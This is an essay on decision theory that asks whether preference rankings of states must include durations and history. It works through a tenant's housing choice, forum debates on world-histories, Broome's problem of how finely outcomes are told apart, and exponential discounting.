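# Whether preferences must include time and history to describe real decisions

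## Rankings of states and the objection that they leave out time

Decision theory studies how an agent (usually a person, sometimes a firm or a machine) chooses among options, and how it ought to choose. Most versions start from preferences, which are comparisons of the form "this rather than that". Economists and philosophers both rely on preferences, but in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that no treatment yet meets the needs of every discipline.

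Models of decisions often represent an agent's preferences as a ranking of states from worst to best. A state is a description of how things are at one moment, in as much detail as the modeller chooses. The ranking does not include dates, durations or what came before. Critics object that real decisions depend on these things, so such a ranking misdescribes what people do.

Suppose a tenant lives in a noisy flat (A). She would rather live in a quiet flat across town (C), and she would rather stay where she is than sleep on a friend's sofa (B). Theorists write $x \succeq y$ when the agent finds $x$ at least as good as $y$, and $x \succ y$ when she finds it strictly better, so here $C \succ A \succ B$. They usually require preferences to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that the agent can rank every pair of states, with ties allowed. Transitivity means that if $x \succeq y$ and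 $y \succeq z$, then $x \succeq z$. Given her other two preferences, the tenant must prefer the quiet flat to the sofa.

A utility function represents the ranking by giving each state $x$ a number $u(x)$ such that $u(x) \ge u(y)$ exactly when $x \succeq y$. With finitely many states and complete, transitive preferences, such a function always exists. One way to build it is to give each state the number of states, itself included, that it is at least as good as. The sofa gets 1, the noisy flat 2 and the quiet flat 3. This works because transitivity makes the better of two states at least as good as everything the worse one is at least as good as. If the tenant preferred the sofa to the quiet flat while keeping her other two preferences, her preferences would form a cycle. No utility function could represent them, because the noisy flat's number would have to be larger than the sofa's, the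 sofa's larger than the quiet flat's, and the quiet flat's larger than the noisy flat's.

Only the order of these numbers is meaningful. The numbers 300, 2 and 1 represent the tenant's ranking as well as 3, 2 and 1 do. So the ranking doesn't show whether the difference between quiet and noisy is large compared with the difference between noisy and sofa, or how many nights on the sofa the quiet flat is worth to her.

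*subjective total comparative evaluations*, an essay on the concept of preference in economics, defends the view that economists treat preferences as the kind of evaluation named in its title. "Total", on the natural reading, means that the agent has already weighed everything she cares about. If that is right, a ranking of states rests on the strong assumption that the states include everything that matters to her, because the ranking compares nothing else.

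### The three-state diagram

On 11 May 2025 the blogger nostalgebraist posted *a confusion about preference orderings* on LessWrong, a discussion forum where rational choice is a common topic. The post begins with a type of diagram familiar to readers there, in which letters stand for states of the world and an arrow from A to C means that the agent prefers C to A. nostalgebraist spells out the assumption that only states can be better or worse, and that the two states an arrow connects are always enough to determine its direction. The agent has no further preferences, left out of the diagram, about the order in which it passes through states or the time at which it is in a particular state.

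The first diagram has three states, and the tenant's case fits it. The agent prefers C to A and A to B, and it starts in A. It can't move directly from A to C, but it can move from A to B and from B to C. (The tenant, say, cannot pay the deposit on the quiet flat until she gets back the deposit on the noisy one, which happens only after she moves out.) nostalgebraist answers that the agent should obviously go to B, since it can then reach C in one step. Yet the agent likes B less than A, so the right plan begins with a move against an arrow in the diagram. An agent that moved only to states it liked better would never leave A.

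People often put up with a bad month for the sake of a good year, and nostalgebraist openly worries that this observation is trivial. The objection is that writers on rational preference often take an arrow between two states to mean both that the agent prefers one to the other and that it will only ever move along the arrow. An example with three states is enough to show that these meanings are different.

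The word "obviously" depends on an assumption that nostalgebraist makes in a footnote. The footnote admits to being vague about how the agent combines its preferences across time, and supposes that any extra weight on the near future is too small to undermine the conclusion. One reader argued that if the post ignores time and path, then an agent that can go from A to B and from B to C can go from A to C, so the diagram should have a direct arrow from A to C. nostalgebraist replied that the stipulation meant only that someone who knows the diagram and the current state can work out what the agent ought to do next. The agent may still discount the future, so that reaching C through B is worth less to it than going straight to C. This seems to me a sizeable concession, because it brings time back in through the agent's planning, though not through the ranking.

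### What an arrow can mean

nostalgebraist sets out several things that an arrow from one state to another might mean. It might mean that the agent would make the move if its only options were to move or to stay, and nothing happened afterwards. Read this way, the tenant's arrow runs from the sofa to the noisy flat. Or it might mean that the agent would make the move knowing that further moves may follow. Now the arrow runs from the noisy flat to the sofa, because she has looked ahead before anyone draws it.

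nostalgebraist favours the reading without foresight, and the tenant's case makes it easy to see why. Suppose the owner of the quiet flat waives the deposit. She can now go straight from A to C and has no use for the sofa. If arrows already include foresight, her "preference" between the sofa and the noisy flat has just reversed, though she likes each of them exactly as much as before. Every clever plan of several steps would rewrite the agent's preferences in this way, and one could no longer tell what it wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means.

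The standard mathematics of sequential decisions uses separate terms, which avoids the confusion. nostalgebraist takes them from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards.

| Term | What it describes | In the tenant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | How good a state is to be in, whether or not the agent can get there | Quiet flat above noisy flat, noisy flat above sofa |
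| Transitions | Which states the agent can move to from where it is | No direct move from the noisy flat to the quiet one |
| Value | How good a state is once the agent has planned ahead from it | The sofa may come out above the noisy flat |
| Policy | What the agent does in each state | Move to the sofa, then to the quiet flat |

In the simplest case, with no element of chance, the value of a state $s$ is

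$$V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{s'} V(s').$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward for one period in $s$, and $s'$ runs over the states in which the agent can spend the next period, including $s$ itself if it can stay put. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks value for each period of delay. Under the best policy, the agent picks the $s'$ with the highest value, so it climbs in value at every step but not necessarily in reward. The tenant moves to the sofa when $V(B) > V(A)$, which can hold even if $R(B) < R(A)$.

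This equation depends on the size of the rewards $R$ as well as their order, so two sets of rewards with the same order can lead to opposite choices. Under one set the tenant goes to the sofa, and under the other she stays at home. As nostalgebraist notes, rewards that are single numbers also cannot represent circular preferences. A separate argument is therefore needed to show whether such preferences are irrational, or whether a trader could use them to drain the agent of money.

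### The objection about time

A reader's comment on *a confusion about preference orderings* raises a different objection to the diagrams. The commenter suspects that people do a lot of handwaving whenever they apply the theory to actual decisions. The commenter writes that the diagrams omit time, including "how long spent in worse states, and how long the preferred state lasts", whereas human decisions seem always to involve timeframes and path-dependency.

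The comment is only a few sentences long and comes with no data, and "always" is surely too strong. Choosing between two sandwiches at a counter is very close to the one-step case, and a ranking of sandwiches will predict the choice well enough. Leaving something out is also not a fault in itself. *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025), a post on a statistics blog hosted at Columbia University, describes decision theory as "a method, not a description of total reality" and recommends trying several framings of the same problem. A modeller may leave out time whenever including it would not change the predicted choice. The objection matters where including time would change the prediction, and there it contains three claims that could each be true without the others.

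The time the tenant would spend in the worse state can change her choice. If her deposit comes back within a week, she will probably put up with the sofa. If it takes eighteen months, she may well stay where she is. The three states, their order and the available moves are the same in both cases, so the objection is right that a bare ranking cannot predict both choices. This does not yet show that her preferences must include time, because a planner that gives every week on the sofa the same low reward, and adds up the weeks, could recommend moving in one case and staying in the other. The planner would need rewards with meaningful sizes, not just an order, and would need to know how long each stage lasts, but each reward would still depend only on the state.

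Adding up the months spent in a preferred state can account for how long it lasts. This explains why a one-month sublet of the quiet flat justifies less time on the sofa than a ten-year lease. The objection that rankings leave out time is harder to answer if the value of a month depends on how many months came before it. For example, the tenant may stop noticing the quiet after the first year. A month in the flat would then be worth less later than it was early on, so no fixed monthly number for "quiet flat" would be right.

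The claim about path is different because it can hold even when everything lasts the same length of time. *how path dependent are human values*, a question on the same forum, describes a case in which someone perfectly clones a person and then removes the original from existence. The resulting state of the world could be identical to one in which nobody had touched the original, yet people may not regard the two as equally good. In this case, the agent cares about how the state came about. The past can also matter by changing the agent. The same question describes hidden variables behind a person's values. If these affect one another over time, predicting what the person will value requires knowing the whole trajectory of the world, not just its latest state. For example, a tenant who has spent a year on a sofa might come to care less about comfort, or much more.

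Ordinary examples of path-dependence need care because the past usually leaves traces in the present. If the tenant got the quiet flat by breaking a promise to a friend, the friend's anger is part of the present state. A modeller who leaves it out has described the state too coarsely, and has not found a preference about the past. The clone case is unusual because it is stipulated to leave no such traces.

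### Two senses of "must"

The claim that preferences must include time and history can mean that no ranking of states predicts people's choices if the states leave out dates, durations and the past. It can also mean, more strongly, that no ranking of states could predict those choices, whatever the states included.

The stronger version fails almost at once. nostalgebraist mentions the remedy in passing, before drawing any conclusions: to model preferences about trajectories, bring them "inside the diagram" with a larger set of states, such as being in A after having followed a particular trajectory. In the extreme, one can let each enlarged state be the entire history so far,

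$$h_t = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_t),$$

where the $s$'s are the original states and the $a$'s the actions taken between them. Any ranking of complete histories is then also a ranking of enlarged states. Nothing about time or path can escape it, because the description already contains every duration and every earlier event.

Including the complete history in each state answers the objection, but the resulting ranking could fit any behaviour and so would not predict much. A complete history never happens twice, so an observer who has watched the tenant choose once learns nothing about her next choice without assuming something about which histories are alike. People who defend rankings of states usually want a short description of the present that recurs, so that what the agent chose last time is evidence about what it will choose next time.

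The weaker version is therefore the claim still in question, and what follows tests it. The test needs pairs of situations that share the same states and differ only in how long those states last or in what came before them. A changed choice is not enough by itself, since a planner that adds up fixed rewards can also choose differently when the durations change. Fixed rewards may still explain the tenant's choice if she refuses the quiet flat only because the sofa would last eighteen months. They cannot explain it if she would accept the flat after one past and refuse it after another, with the same present state and the same prospects.

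## Choosing what the preferences rank

Before anyone can test whether the past matters to the tenant, a modeller has to decide what her preferences compare. Suppose the modeller follows her for ten months, and in each month she lives in the noisy flat, on the sofa or in the quiet flat. Her preferences could then rank any of these:

| Object | Example | Number of objects |
|---|---|---|
| State | On the sofa | 3 |
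| Dated state | On the sofa in month 4 | 30 |
| Spell | Two months on the sofa without a break | 30 |
| State at one chosen time | In the quiet flat in month 10 | 3 |
| History | Two months in the noisy flat, one on the sofa, seven in the quiet flat | 59,049 |

Ranking bare states addresses none of the critics' complaints, which concern time spent in worse states, time spent in better ones, and the path taken. But it requires very little data, because three comparisons determine the whole ranking and each month's choice is evidence about the next.

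If states are dated, the tenant can want quiet more in the month before her exams than in August, which does not seem irrational. But adding dates alone resolves none of the complaints, because "on the sofa in month 4" is the same object whether she arrived that month or three months earlier. Besides increasing the number of objects tenfold, dating the states makes it harder to infer preferences from choices. Month 4 comes only once, so her choice then is no evidence about month 5 unless the modeller assumes some regularity, such as a constant discount factor.

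Ranking spells resolves both complaints about duration, because ten months in the quiet flat need not be worth ten times as much as one. The complaint about path remains. Spells are also awkward to use, because the tenant must act before she knows how long her current spell will last. In her second month on the sofa, she can't tell whether she will be there for three months or nine. Most plans also contain several spells, and a ranking of single spells doesn't settle whether two months on the sofa followed by eight in the quiet flat are better than ten in the noisy one. The modeller could rank ordered sequences of spells, but that amounts to ranking whole histories.

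If her preferences rank only where she lives in month 10, the model assumes the complaints are irrelevant. Such a tenant would accept nine months on the sofa as readily as one, and she wouldn't mind losing the quiet flat in month 11. Few people feel that way about housing, though someone who needs a visa by 1 June may feel that way about the visa. But such a narrow ranking is short and gives the modeller a clear standard for judging whether the agent's actions along the way serve it.

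Ranking whole histories resolves all the complaints at once, but there are a great many histories to rank. Three possibilities in each of ten months give $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ histories, before counting anything she did along the way, and twenty months give about 3.5 billion. Even ten months give about 1.7 billion pairs to compare. Transitivity lets the modeller infer most of the answers from the others, but a questionnaire made of pairwise comparisons would still need at least about 850,000 questions to guarantee finding a strict ranking.

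### The dispute over world-histories

Under nostalgebraist's post, the commenter fbacus argued that the proper objects of preference are complete world-histories, "maximally specific ways the world could be", including past and future. Anything coarser is an approximation, though often a harmless one. If a bet either pays 10 dollars or costs 5, someone who wants more money whatever else happens can pretend that the world has only two possible outcomes. On this view, the three-state diagram has the wrong labels. The tenant is comparing "stay in the noisy flat indefinitely" with "spend a while on the sofa and then live in the quiet flat", rather than just the noisy flat with the sofa, and it isn't puzzling that she would prefer the history that ends in the quiet flat.

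nostalgebraist didn't buy it. Some of the best-known arguments in decision theory concern an agent that makes several choices in a row from preferences that stay the same. The money pump is one: a series of trades, each preferred when offered, that leaves the agent with what it had at first but less money. If decision theory were only about complete histories, nostalgebraist argued, everyone would have dismissed such arguments as category errors, and instead many people take them seriously.

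nostalgebraist also pointed out that, outside science fiction, nobody chooses between two complete specifications of the rest of their life. Nor do people have ready-made preferences about such things. They would have to work them out from their preferences about particular events at particular times, which are the ones they use in real decisions. Worse, a theory of complete histories would constrain almost nothing. Everything that happens within a history disappears behind a label such as "A", so an agent whose tastes changed senselessly from one moment to the next could still have a perfectly transitive ranking of A, B and C. What remains, according to nostalgebraist, is "dull, trivial, and unmotivated mathematics".

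fbacus answered the point about real choices by grouping histories. Philosophers who rank possible worlds don't suppose that anyone cares about every detail. People are indifferent between most pairs of histories, and the modeller can treat a group of equally good ones as a single outcome. fbacus feels no preference about what condition the universe was in five billion years ago, so long as the 100 dollars arrive. That is ordinary indifference, and it is as easy to notice as a preference for 100 dollars over 10. When the tenant decides whether to take the sofa, she chooses between two ways of spreading probability over such groups.

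Grouping histories can make the problem much smaller. If the tenant cares only about her total months in each place, the 59,049 histories fall into 66 groups. If she also cares where she ends up, there are 165. If only the last month matters, there are 3, and the preferences again rank only the state at one chosen time. So the size of the full list is no objection to fbacus, as long as someone can say what the agent cares about.

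The groups do have to contain histories that the agent finds equally good. Otherwise the value of a group depends on her beliefs as well as her tastes. Another commenter gave the formula

$$U(E) = \sum_{\omega \in E} P(\omega \mid E)\, U(\omega),$$

where $E$ is a group of histories, $\omega$ is a single history in it, and $P(\omega \mid E)$ is the probability of that history given that one of the group occurs. Suppose "take the sofa" covers a quick route to the quiet flat, worth 8 to the tenant, and a slow one, worth 2, while staying put is worth 5. If she thinks the quick route has a 90% chance, taking the sofa is worth 7.4. If she hears that her landlord is slow with deposits and lowers the chance to 10%, it is worth 2.6. Her preference between the groups has reversed although she likes every history exactly as much as before. A modeller who took that for a change of taste would be confusing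 what she wants with what she expects.

nostalgebraist is still right that people often build preferences about long stretches of life out of preferences about their parts. If the tenant's ranking of histories always matches the sum of fixed monthly amounts, the monthly amounts do all the work and the histories add nothing. The histories earn their keep only if no such sum fits. Which of these is true of a given person is a matter for observation, and neither commenter offered any.

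fbacus replied to the charge of emptiness too. Sequential choices are choices about which history will come about, and if the groups are coarse enough, an agent with cyclic preferences can still trade its way to an outcome it likes less, as fbacus illustrated with tickets for next Monday's shirt. The argument needs one assumption, that the trades made along the way don't themselves change what the agent wants. fbacus calls it "pretty safe" for humans. It may well be safe for shirts, but someone who thinks that human decisions always depend on the path will want evidence for it. In any case the constraint comes from the grouping, and a theory that ranks complete histories doesn't tell anyone how to group them.

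### Ranking only a future state

In the same comments, Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, argued instead that having a utility function is trivial unless its input is something like the state of the world at a certain time in the future. On this view, an agent would have circular preferences in the usual sense if it preferred B to A, C to B and A to C as outcomes at a fixed time $T$. Someone who likes to visit three cities in turn, over and over, has no circular preference of this kind.

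Byrnes argues this more fully in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, where he compares two earlier posts. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that an agent with preferences over future states must act like a utility maximiser or fall short by its own standards. Rohin Shah replied in 2018 that an agent with preferences over whole histories can do anything and still maximise utility.

Shah's claim is easy to prove. Let $\pi$ be any rule of behaviour, however silly, that picks an action after every possible past. For each complete history $h$, set

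$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one that } \pi \text{ picks,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ gets 1 for certain, and no agent can get more. So $\pi$ is optimal for some ranking of histories, and watching the agent could never show that it was failing to get what it wanted.

In an example Byrnes takes from Yudkowsky's post, a restaurant customer repeatedly pays a cent to swap one pizza for another and keeps ending up with the original pizza. This looks self-defeating if the customer cares about which pizza to eat. But Byrnes points out that a customer who doesn't care about pizza and enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen is buying cheap entertainment.

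If the modeller ranks only what the customer ends up eating and paying, the entertainment doesn't count and the circling is just a loss. So under Byrnes's restriction, the theory does rule out some behaviour. The restriction is far too narrow to describe people, and Byrnes doesn't claim that it does. He says that people have preferences about future states and about other things too, and gives the example of going to a football game, an idea that includes what happens during the outing as well as its results. The tenant's dislike of the sofa is a preference of this kind. Ranking only where she lives in month 10 keeps the theory from being trivial, but it leaves out the months that the critics asked about.

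Even this restriction works only while the description of the future state stays coarse. If the final state includes the tenant's diary, bank statements and memories, it contains a nearly complete record of her route, and the modeller can rewrite almost any preference about the route as a preference about the final state. In the extreme case where only one route leads to each final state, every route is the best way to reach its final state. The modeller can still tell the two kinds of preference apart in practice by asking whether the tenant would be content to forge her diary, as she would be if she cared only about what it says in month 10.

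### The emptiness problem

Fixing a date, then, doesn't stop a ranking from fitting everything. What matters is how finely the modeller may tell outcomes apart, and philosophers have studied that question without any reference to time. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, sets it out with an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains in order to stay at home would be cowardly. Writing $H$, $R$ and $M$ for the three options, his preferences are

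$$H \succ R \succ M \succ H.$$

This is a cycle, yet Maurice's reasons are fairly sensible. The usual remedy is to split the outcome "home" in two. Let $H_n$ be staying home without being a coward and $H_c$ be staying home as a coward. Maurice's preferences are then $H_n \succ R \succ M \succ H_c$, which contain no cycle.

This remedy is too permissive because it works for everybody. Filipović imagines Herb, an investor whose only aim is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, and explains that he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" count as different outcomes, Herb's preferences are transitive too. Any cycle through A, B and C disappears once "A rather than B" and "A rather than C" are different outcomes, so no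 observable choice could violate transitivity.

Given $H_n \succ R \succ M \succ H_c$, transitivity still requires Maurice to prefer $H_n$ to $H_c$. But he can never choose directly between them, because whether staying at home is cowardly depends on what else was on offer. No direct choice can therefore confirm that he has this preference.

Dates and histories give the modeller even more ways to split an outcome. If the tenant takes the quiet flat in March and refuses it in April, the modeller can treat "quiet flat in March" and "quiet flat in April" as different outcomes. If two refusals in the same month differ only in what came before, the modeller can add that history to the descriptions. fbacus's appeal to indifference is therefore incomplete. Grouping equally good histories works if the agent's indifferences are known, but a modeller who infers them only from the choices in question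 can always split a group when a choice doesn't fit.

Splitting an outcome is sometimes legitimate. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite guest takes the medium piece of cake from a plate with a small, a medium and a large piece, but takes the small piece when the plate has only the small and the medium. If she picks the medium piece from three, she should still pick it when the large piece, which she didn't choose, is missing. Her choices violate this basic condition of consistency.

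One way to reconcile her choices with the condition is to describe each outcome by which piece she gets and which pieces she leaves for others. The two plates then have no outcomes in common, and the condition holds because it never applies. Another way is to say that she takes the second-largest piece each time. Baccelli and Mongin think that such redescriptions make the condition hold only vacuously. That verdict looks too harsh for "second-largest", because an observer can use that description to predict what she will take from a plate of four. An observer can't make that prediction from the list of what she leaves behind without a further assumption about how she ranks the new outcomes.

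### Broome's requirements of indifference

Broome's own answer, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), is to limit which differences count. As Filipović reports his principle, two outcomes are different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Broome calls such a difference a justifier. He also states the condition as a "rational requirement of indifference", which says that a rational agent must be indifferent between two outcomes that don't differ in a justifier.

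This makes transitivity a real constraint again. Suppose that rationality required Maurice to be indifferent between $H_n$ and $H_c$. His other preferences imply $H_n \succ H_c$, so he would be inconsistent even after splitting the outcome. Herb is presumably in this position, since the name of the rejected company makes no difference to the return on Fiat. But if turning down the mountains really is cowardly, Maurice has a justifier and may keep the two outcomes distinct.

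Broome's principle requires someone to judge, before checking for consistency, which preferences a rational person may have. This is a large philosophical commitment, because many decision theorists follow David Hume in thinking that no single preference is irrational and that reason condemns only inconsistent sets of them. Broome accepts the commitment and uses the emptiness problem as an argument against the Humean view.

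Filipović objects that nobody can say which facts are justifiers. In his variation on the example, Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. Whether this feeling is a justifier depends on whether it changes the value of staying at home. But to know that, one has to know whether Maurice may rationally treat the two evenings differently, so the reasoning is circular. And if feeling silly is a justifier, it's unclear why Herb's hatred of certain comparisons isn't.

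This objection seems right, but it matters more to some users of decision theory than to others. A philosopher needs a list of justifiers to say whether Maurice is rational, but to predict where he will spend the weekend, a modeller needs to know only whether he minds feeling silly.

Several writers have tried to do without Broome's principle. Mamou (2020), in *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*, replies on behalf of the Humeans that standard theory assumes the description of a decision problem captures everything relevant to the agent. This reply helps if the modeller settles the description first. If Herb's choices then form a cycle, either he is inconsistent or the description was incomplete, and an observer can't tell which from Mamou's assumption alone.

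Filipović would rather stop splitting outcomes and accept that requirements such as transitivity hold only in certain domains. One could then demand transitivity of an investor who wants the highest return but not of Maurice. The requirement stays strong where it applies, but someone must decide where it applies, and that takes much the same judgement about what the agent properly cares about as splitting outcomes does.

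Baccelli and Mongin propose a tougher test. They ask what happens when a theorist builds a redescription into a full theory of choice, and one of their cases is the paradox of the economist Maurice Allais. Allais thought it reasonable to take 100 million francs for certain rather than a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. He thought it equally reasonable to take a 10% chance of 500 million rather than an 11% chance of 100 million. Expected utility theory, which values a gamble at the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, rules out this pair of choices. With amounts in millions, the choice of the certain sum requires

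$$0.11\,u(100) > 0.10\,u(500) + 0.01\,u(0),$$

and the other choice requires the opposite.

A defender can reply that "nothing" is a worse outcome when it follows the refusal of a certain fortune, because it brings regret. The outcome then includes a fact about the past. Baccelli and Mongin developed this reply using existing theories of regret and disappointment. They found that the resulting theory either keeps the axiom it was meant to defend or reproduces Allais's choices, but never both. So a redescription can sound convincing in a single case and still fail when someone works out what it implies for other cases.

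The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would still keep the simple averaging rule and put the constraints on the utility function. He accepts that Baccelli and Mongin may be right that this is impractical for models of regret. He also accepts that, for some purposes, defining utility over material goods alone and changing the rule instead may be more convenient.

### The mother's coin toss

The past also enters through chances that the agent has already taken. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, has an example about a mother with one indivisible treat and two children. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to either. Write $X$ and $Y$ for giving the treat to one child or the other, $Z$ for the toss, and $V$ for how much she values each. Then

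$$V(Z) > V(X) = V(Y).$$

Expected utility theory doesn't allow this. It sets $V(Z) = \tfrac{1}{2}V(X) + \tfrac{1}{2}V(Y)$, so the toss would be worth exactly as much as giving the treat to either child.

She tosses the coin and one child wins. The other child asks for a second toss, arguing that she has just said she prefers a toss to handing the treat over. She refuses, as most parents would.

Her refusal conflicts with a principle that the economist Peter Hammond calls consequentialism. Under this principle, an agent at any point in a decision tree should ignore how she got there and consider only what can still happen. (Byrnes uses the word differently, for preferences about future states.) After the toss, the mother has the same choice as before, to hand over the treat or toss the coin. If she ignores the first toss, she must prefer a second one, then a third, and she never gives the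 treat away. Tossing again would also break her plan to toss once and abide by the result. Defenders of expected utility take such cases to show that an agent who ignores the past and sticks to her plans cannot have preferences like the mother's.

Machina's answer is to reject consequentialism. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences*, quote his view that consequentialism amounts to a dynamic form of "the very separability that non-expected utility maximizers reject". Separability here means that the value of the remaining options does not depend on what might have happened on branches now closed. Assuming this means assuming that the mother is wrong to think the losing child's fair chance still counts after it has gone.

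This defence of the mother is convincing, but it goes too far as a general rule. If any past risk may change what an agent wants now, any choice can be excused. Herb, for example, could say that he avoids Fiat on days when he might have bought Volkswagen.

We can avoid choosing between Hammond and Machina in this case if the outcome includes whether the toss that the mother announced decided who got the treat. The outcome has a utility of 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't, whichever child gets the treat. Before the toss, handing the treat over is worth 0 and tossing is worth 1. Afterwards, giving it to the winner is worth 1 and tossing again is worth 0, because a second toss would override the announced one. So the mother tosses once and stops. She now obeys both expected utility theory and Hammond's principle, since her options after the toss lead to different outcomes from her options before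 it. One yes-or-no fact about the past was enough here, but finding the smallest sufficient addition is harder in general.

Whether this describes her fairly depends on what she values. In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, Thoma (2018) asks whether an agent's attitudes to uncertain prospects help define her ends or only reflect the prospects' possible outcomes. If the mother values a fair chance for its own sake, her behaviour does not fail by her own standards and cannot show that she is irrational. The modeller can also check the description against other choices. A mother who values fairness should be as happy to draw straws as to toss a coin, and she should agree to a second toss if the coin turns out to have two heads.

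### A rule for adding a distinction

That kind of check suggests a rule that doesn't need Broome's list of justifiers. The modeller may include a distinction in the outcome if the agent would give something up to get one side of it rather than the other, with everything else in the description equal. This must hold in some choice other than the one that prompted the distinction, and the modeller must write the distinction down before looking at that other choice.

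Maurice can never choose directly between staying at home as a coward and staying at home with a clear conscience, but the rule doesn't require him to, because he can choose whether anyone asks him to go climbing. If he takes a longer way home to avoid the friend who organises the trips, cowardice belongs in the description. Similarly, Herb could pay his broker a small fee to take Volkswagen off the list before he buys Fiat. If he will pay, he wants something besides a high return, and the modeller should record what it is. Otherwise, buying Fiat is the same outcome whether or not Volkswagen is on the list, and his preferences are circular.

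Broome would probably find this rule too permissive. The pizza customer passes easily by paying for other pointless errands, and a taste for them doesn't count as a fault under the rule. That is appropriate when the aim is to predict behaviour. The rule also allows real preferences about the past. In the clone case, many people would pay a great deal to stop the swap.

The options the tenant ranks should specify how long she stays on the sofa if she would pay her landlord to return the deposit sooner even when her date for moving into the quiet flat is already fixed. They should specify the calendar month if she would pay more for quiet in May than in August. They should specify the order of her moves only if she would pay to stay on the sofa first when choosing between two plans with the same number of months in each place.

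## Adding up time in worse and better states

The simplest way to bring duration into the tenant's decision is to give each month a value that depends only on where she spends it, and then add up the months. Later months may count for less. If she is in state $s_t$ after $t$ months, a plan is worth

$$V = R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots$$

where $R$ is again the reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor, both now counted by the month.

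Suppose a month is worth 5 in the noisy flat (A), 2 on the sofa (B) and 8 in the quiet flat (C). The tenant can spend $k$ months on the sofa and then sublet the quiet flat for $m$ months, after which she has to go back to the noisy one. Compared with staying in the noisy flat, she loses 3 for every month on the sofa and gains 3 for every month in the quiet flat. If she doesn't discount later months, the detour gains her $3m - 3k$, so it is better than staying only when $m$ exceeds $k$. For a twelve-month sublet, the detour is better if she spends at most eleven months on the sofa, and she is indifferent at twelve.

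Now let the quiet flat be hers for ever once she gets it, and let $\gamma$ be less than 1. The detour gains her

$$-3(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}) + 3(\gamma^k + \gamma^{k+1} + \dots) = \frac{3(2\gamma^k - 1)}{1 - \gamma},$$

which is positive when $\gamma^k > \tfrac{1}{2}$. Since $0.9^6$ is about 0.53 and $0.9^7$ about 0.48, a tenant with a discount factor of 0.9 will put up with six months on the sofa for a lifetime of quiet, but not seven. The bad months come first, so discounting shrinks the gains more than the losses. The effect on a temporary sublet is small at first and then grows quickly:

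| Months on the sofa | Shortest sublet worth it, no discounting | Shortest sublet worth it, $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 12 |
| 6 | 7 | 21 |
| 7 | 8 | None is long enough |

Next, lower the quiet flat from 8 to 5.5. The tenant still ranks it above the noisy flat, and the noisy flat above the sofa. For a quiet flat that lasts for ever, the detour pays when

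$$\gamma^k > \frac{R(A) - R(B)}{R(C) - R(B)}.$$

The right-hand side rises from 3/6 to 3/3.5, or about 0.86. With a discount factor of 0.9, the condition holds for $k = 1$ but fails for $k = 2$, because $0.9^2 = 0.81$. So she will now accept at most one month on the sofa, though her ranking of the three states has not changed.

The fraction measures how far up the scale from sofa to quiet flat the noisy flat lies, and it can be any number between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking. So for any discount factor below 1 and any wait, some rewards that fit the ranking make her go and others make her stay. A state-only ranking therefore doesn't determine the choice, even for someone who knows how long each stage lasts and how patient she is. The formula also shows how weak discounting must be for the one-step detour in *a confusion about preference orderings* to be obviously right. The discount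 factor must be above 0.5 with the first set of rewards and above 0.86 with the second.

Durations therefore affect the decision, as the critics say, but fixed rewards can account for this if the sizes of the rewards are meaningful. A modeller can use durations to measure those sizes. If a tenant who doesn't discount the future would accept at most four months on the sofa in exchange for a year of quiet, the step from noisy to quiet is worth a third of the step from sofa to noisy.

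Adding 10 to all three rewards would change none of these results, because both plans cover the same months. The zero point matters when a choice affects the number of periods. Schwarz's *Aggregating utility across time* compares a short life of one period worth 10 with a long life of eleven periods worth 1 each. The long life has the higher total, 11 against 10. Subtracting 2 from every period's value reverses the order, with −11 for the long life against 8 for the short one. Averaging avoids this problem but ranks some lives wrongly. For example, a life that starts with six periods worth 10 each has a higher average if it ends with one miserable period worth −5 than if it ends with three tolerable periods worth 3 each.

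Schwarz concludes that utility should attach to whole sequences, without assuming that it can be split into amounts for each stage. This is a good reason to be cautious about decisions that lengthen or shorten a life. But the tenant will live through the same number of months in either flat, so Schwarz's conclusion gives no reason to stop adding them up.

### What the sum assumes

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed this model in 1937. The philosopher Craig Callender (2021), in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, identifies three assumptions it makes about time. First, the reward doesn't depend on the date, so a month in the quiet flat is worth 8 before discounting, whether it comes this year or next. Second, the discount doesn't depend on what is delayed, so the tenant can't be patient about housing and impatient about cake. Third, each extra month of delay removes the same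 proportion of the remaining value, so the weights fall exponentially, which is why the model is called "exponential discounting".

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, began instead with conditions on the utility of an endless consumption programme. A few simple conditions imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programmes, so a theorist who accepts them doesn't have to assume separately that people want good things sooner. *The Koopmans Axiomatization* sets out the conditions, two of which are relevant to the tenant.

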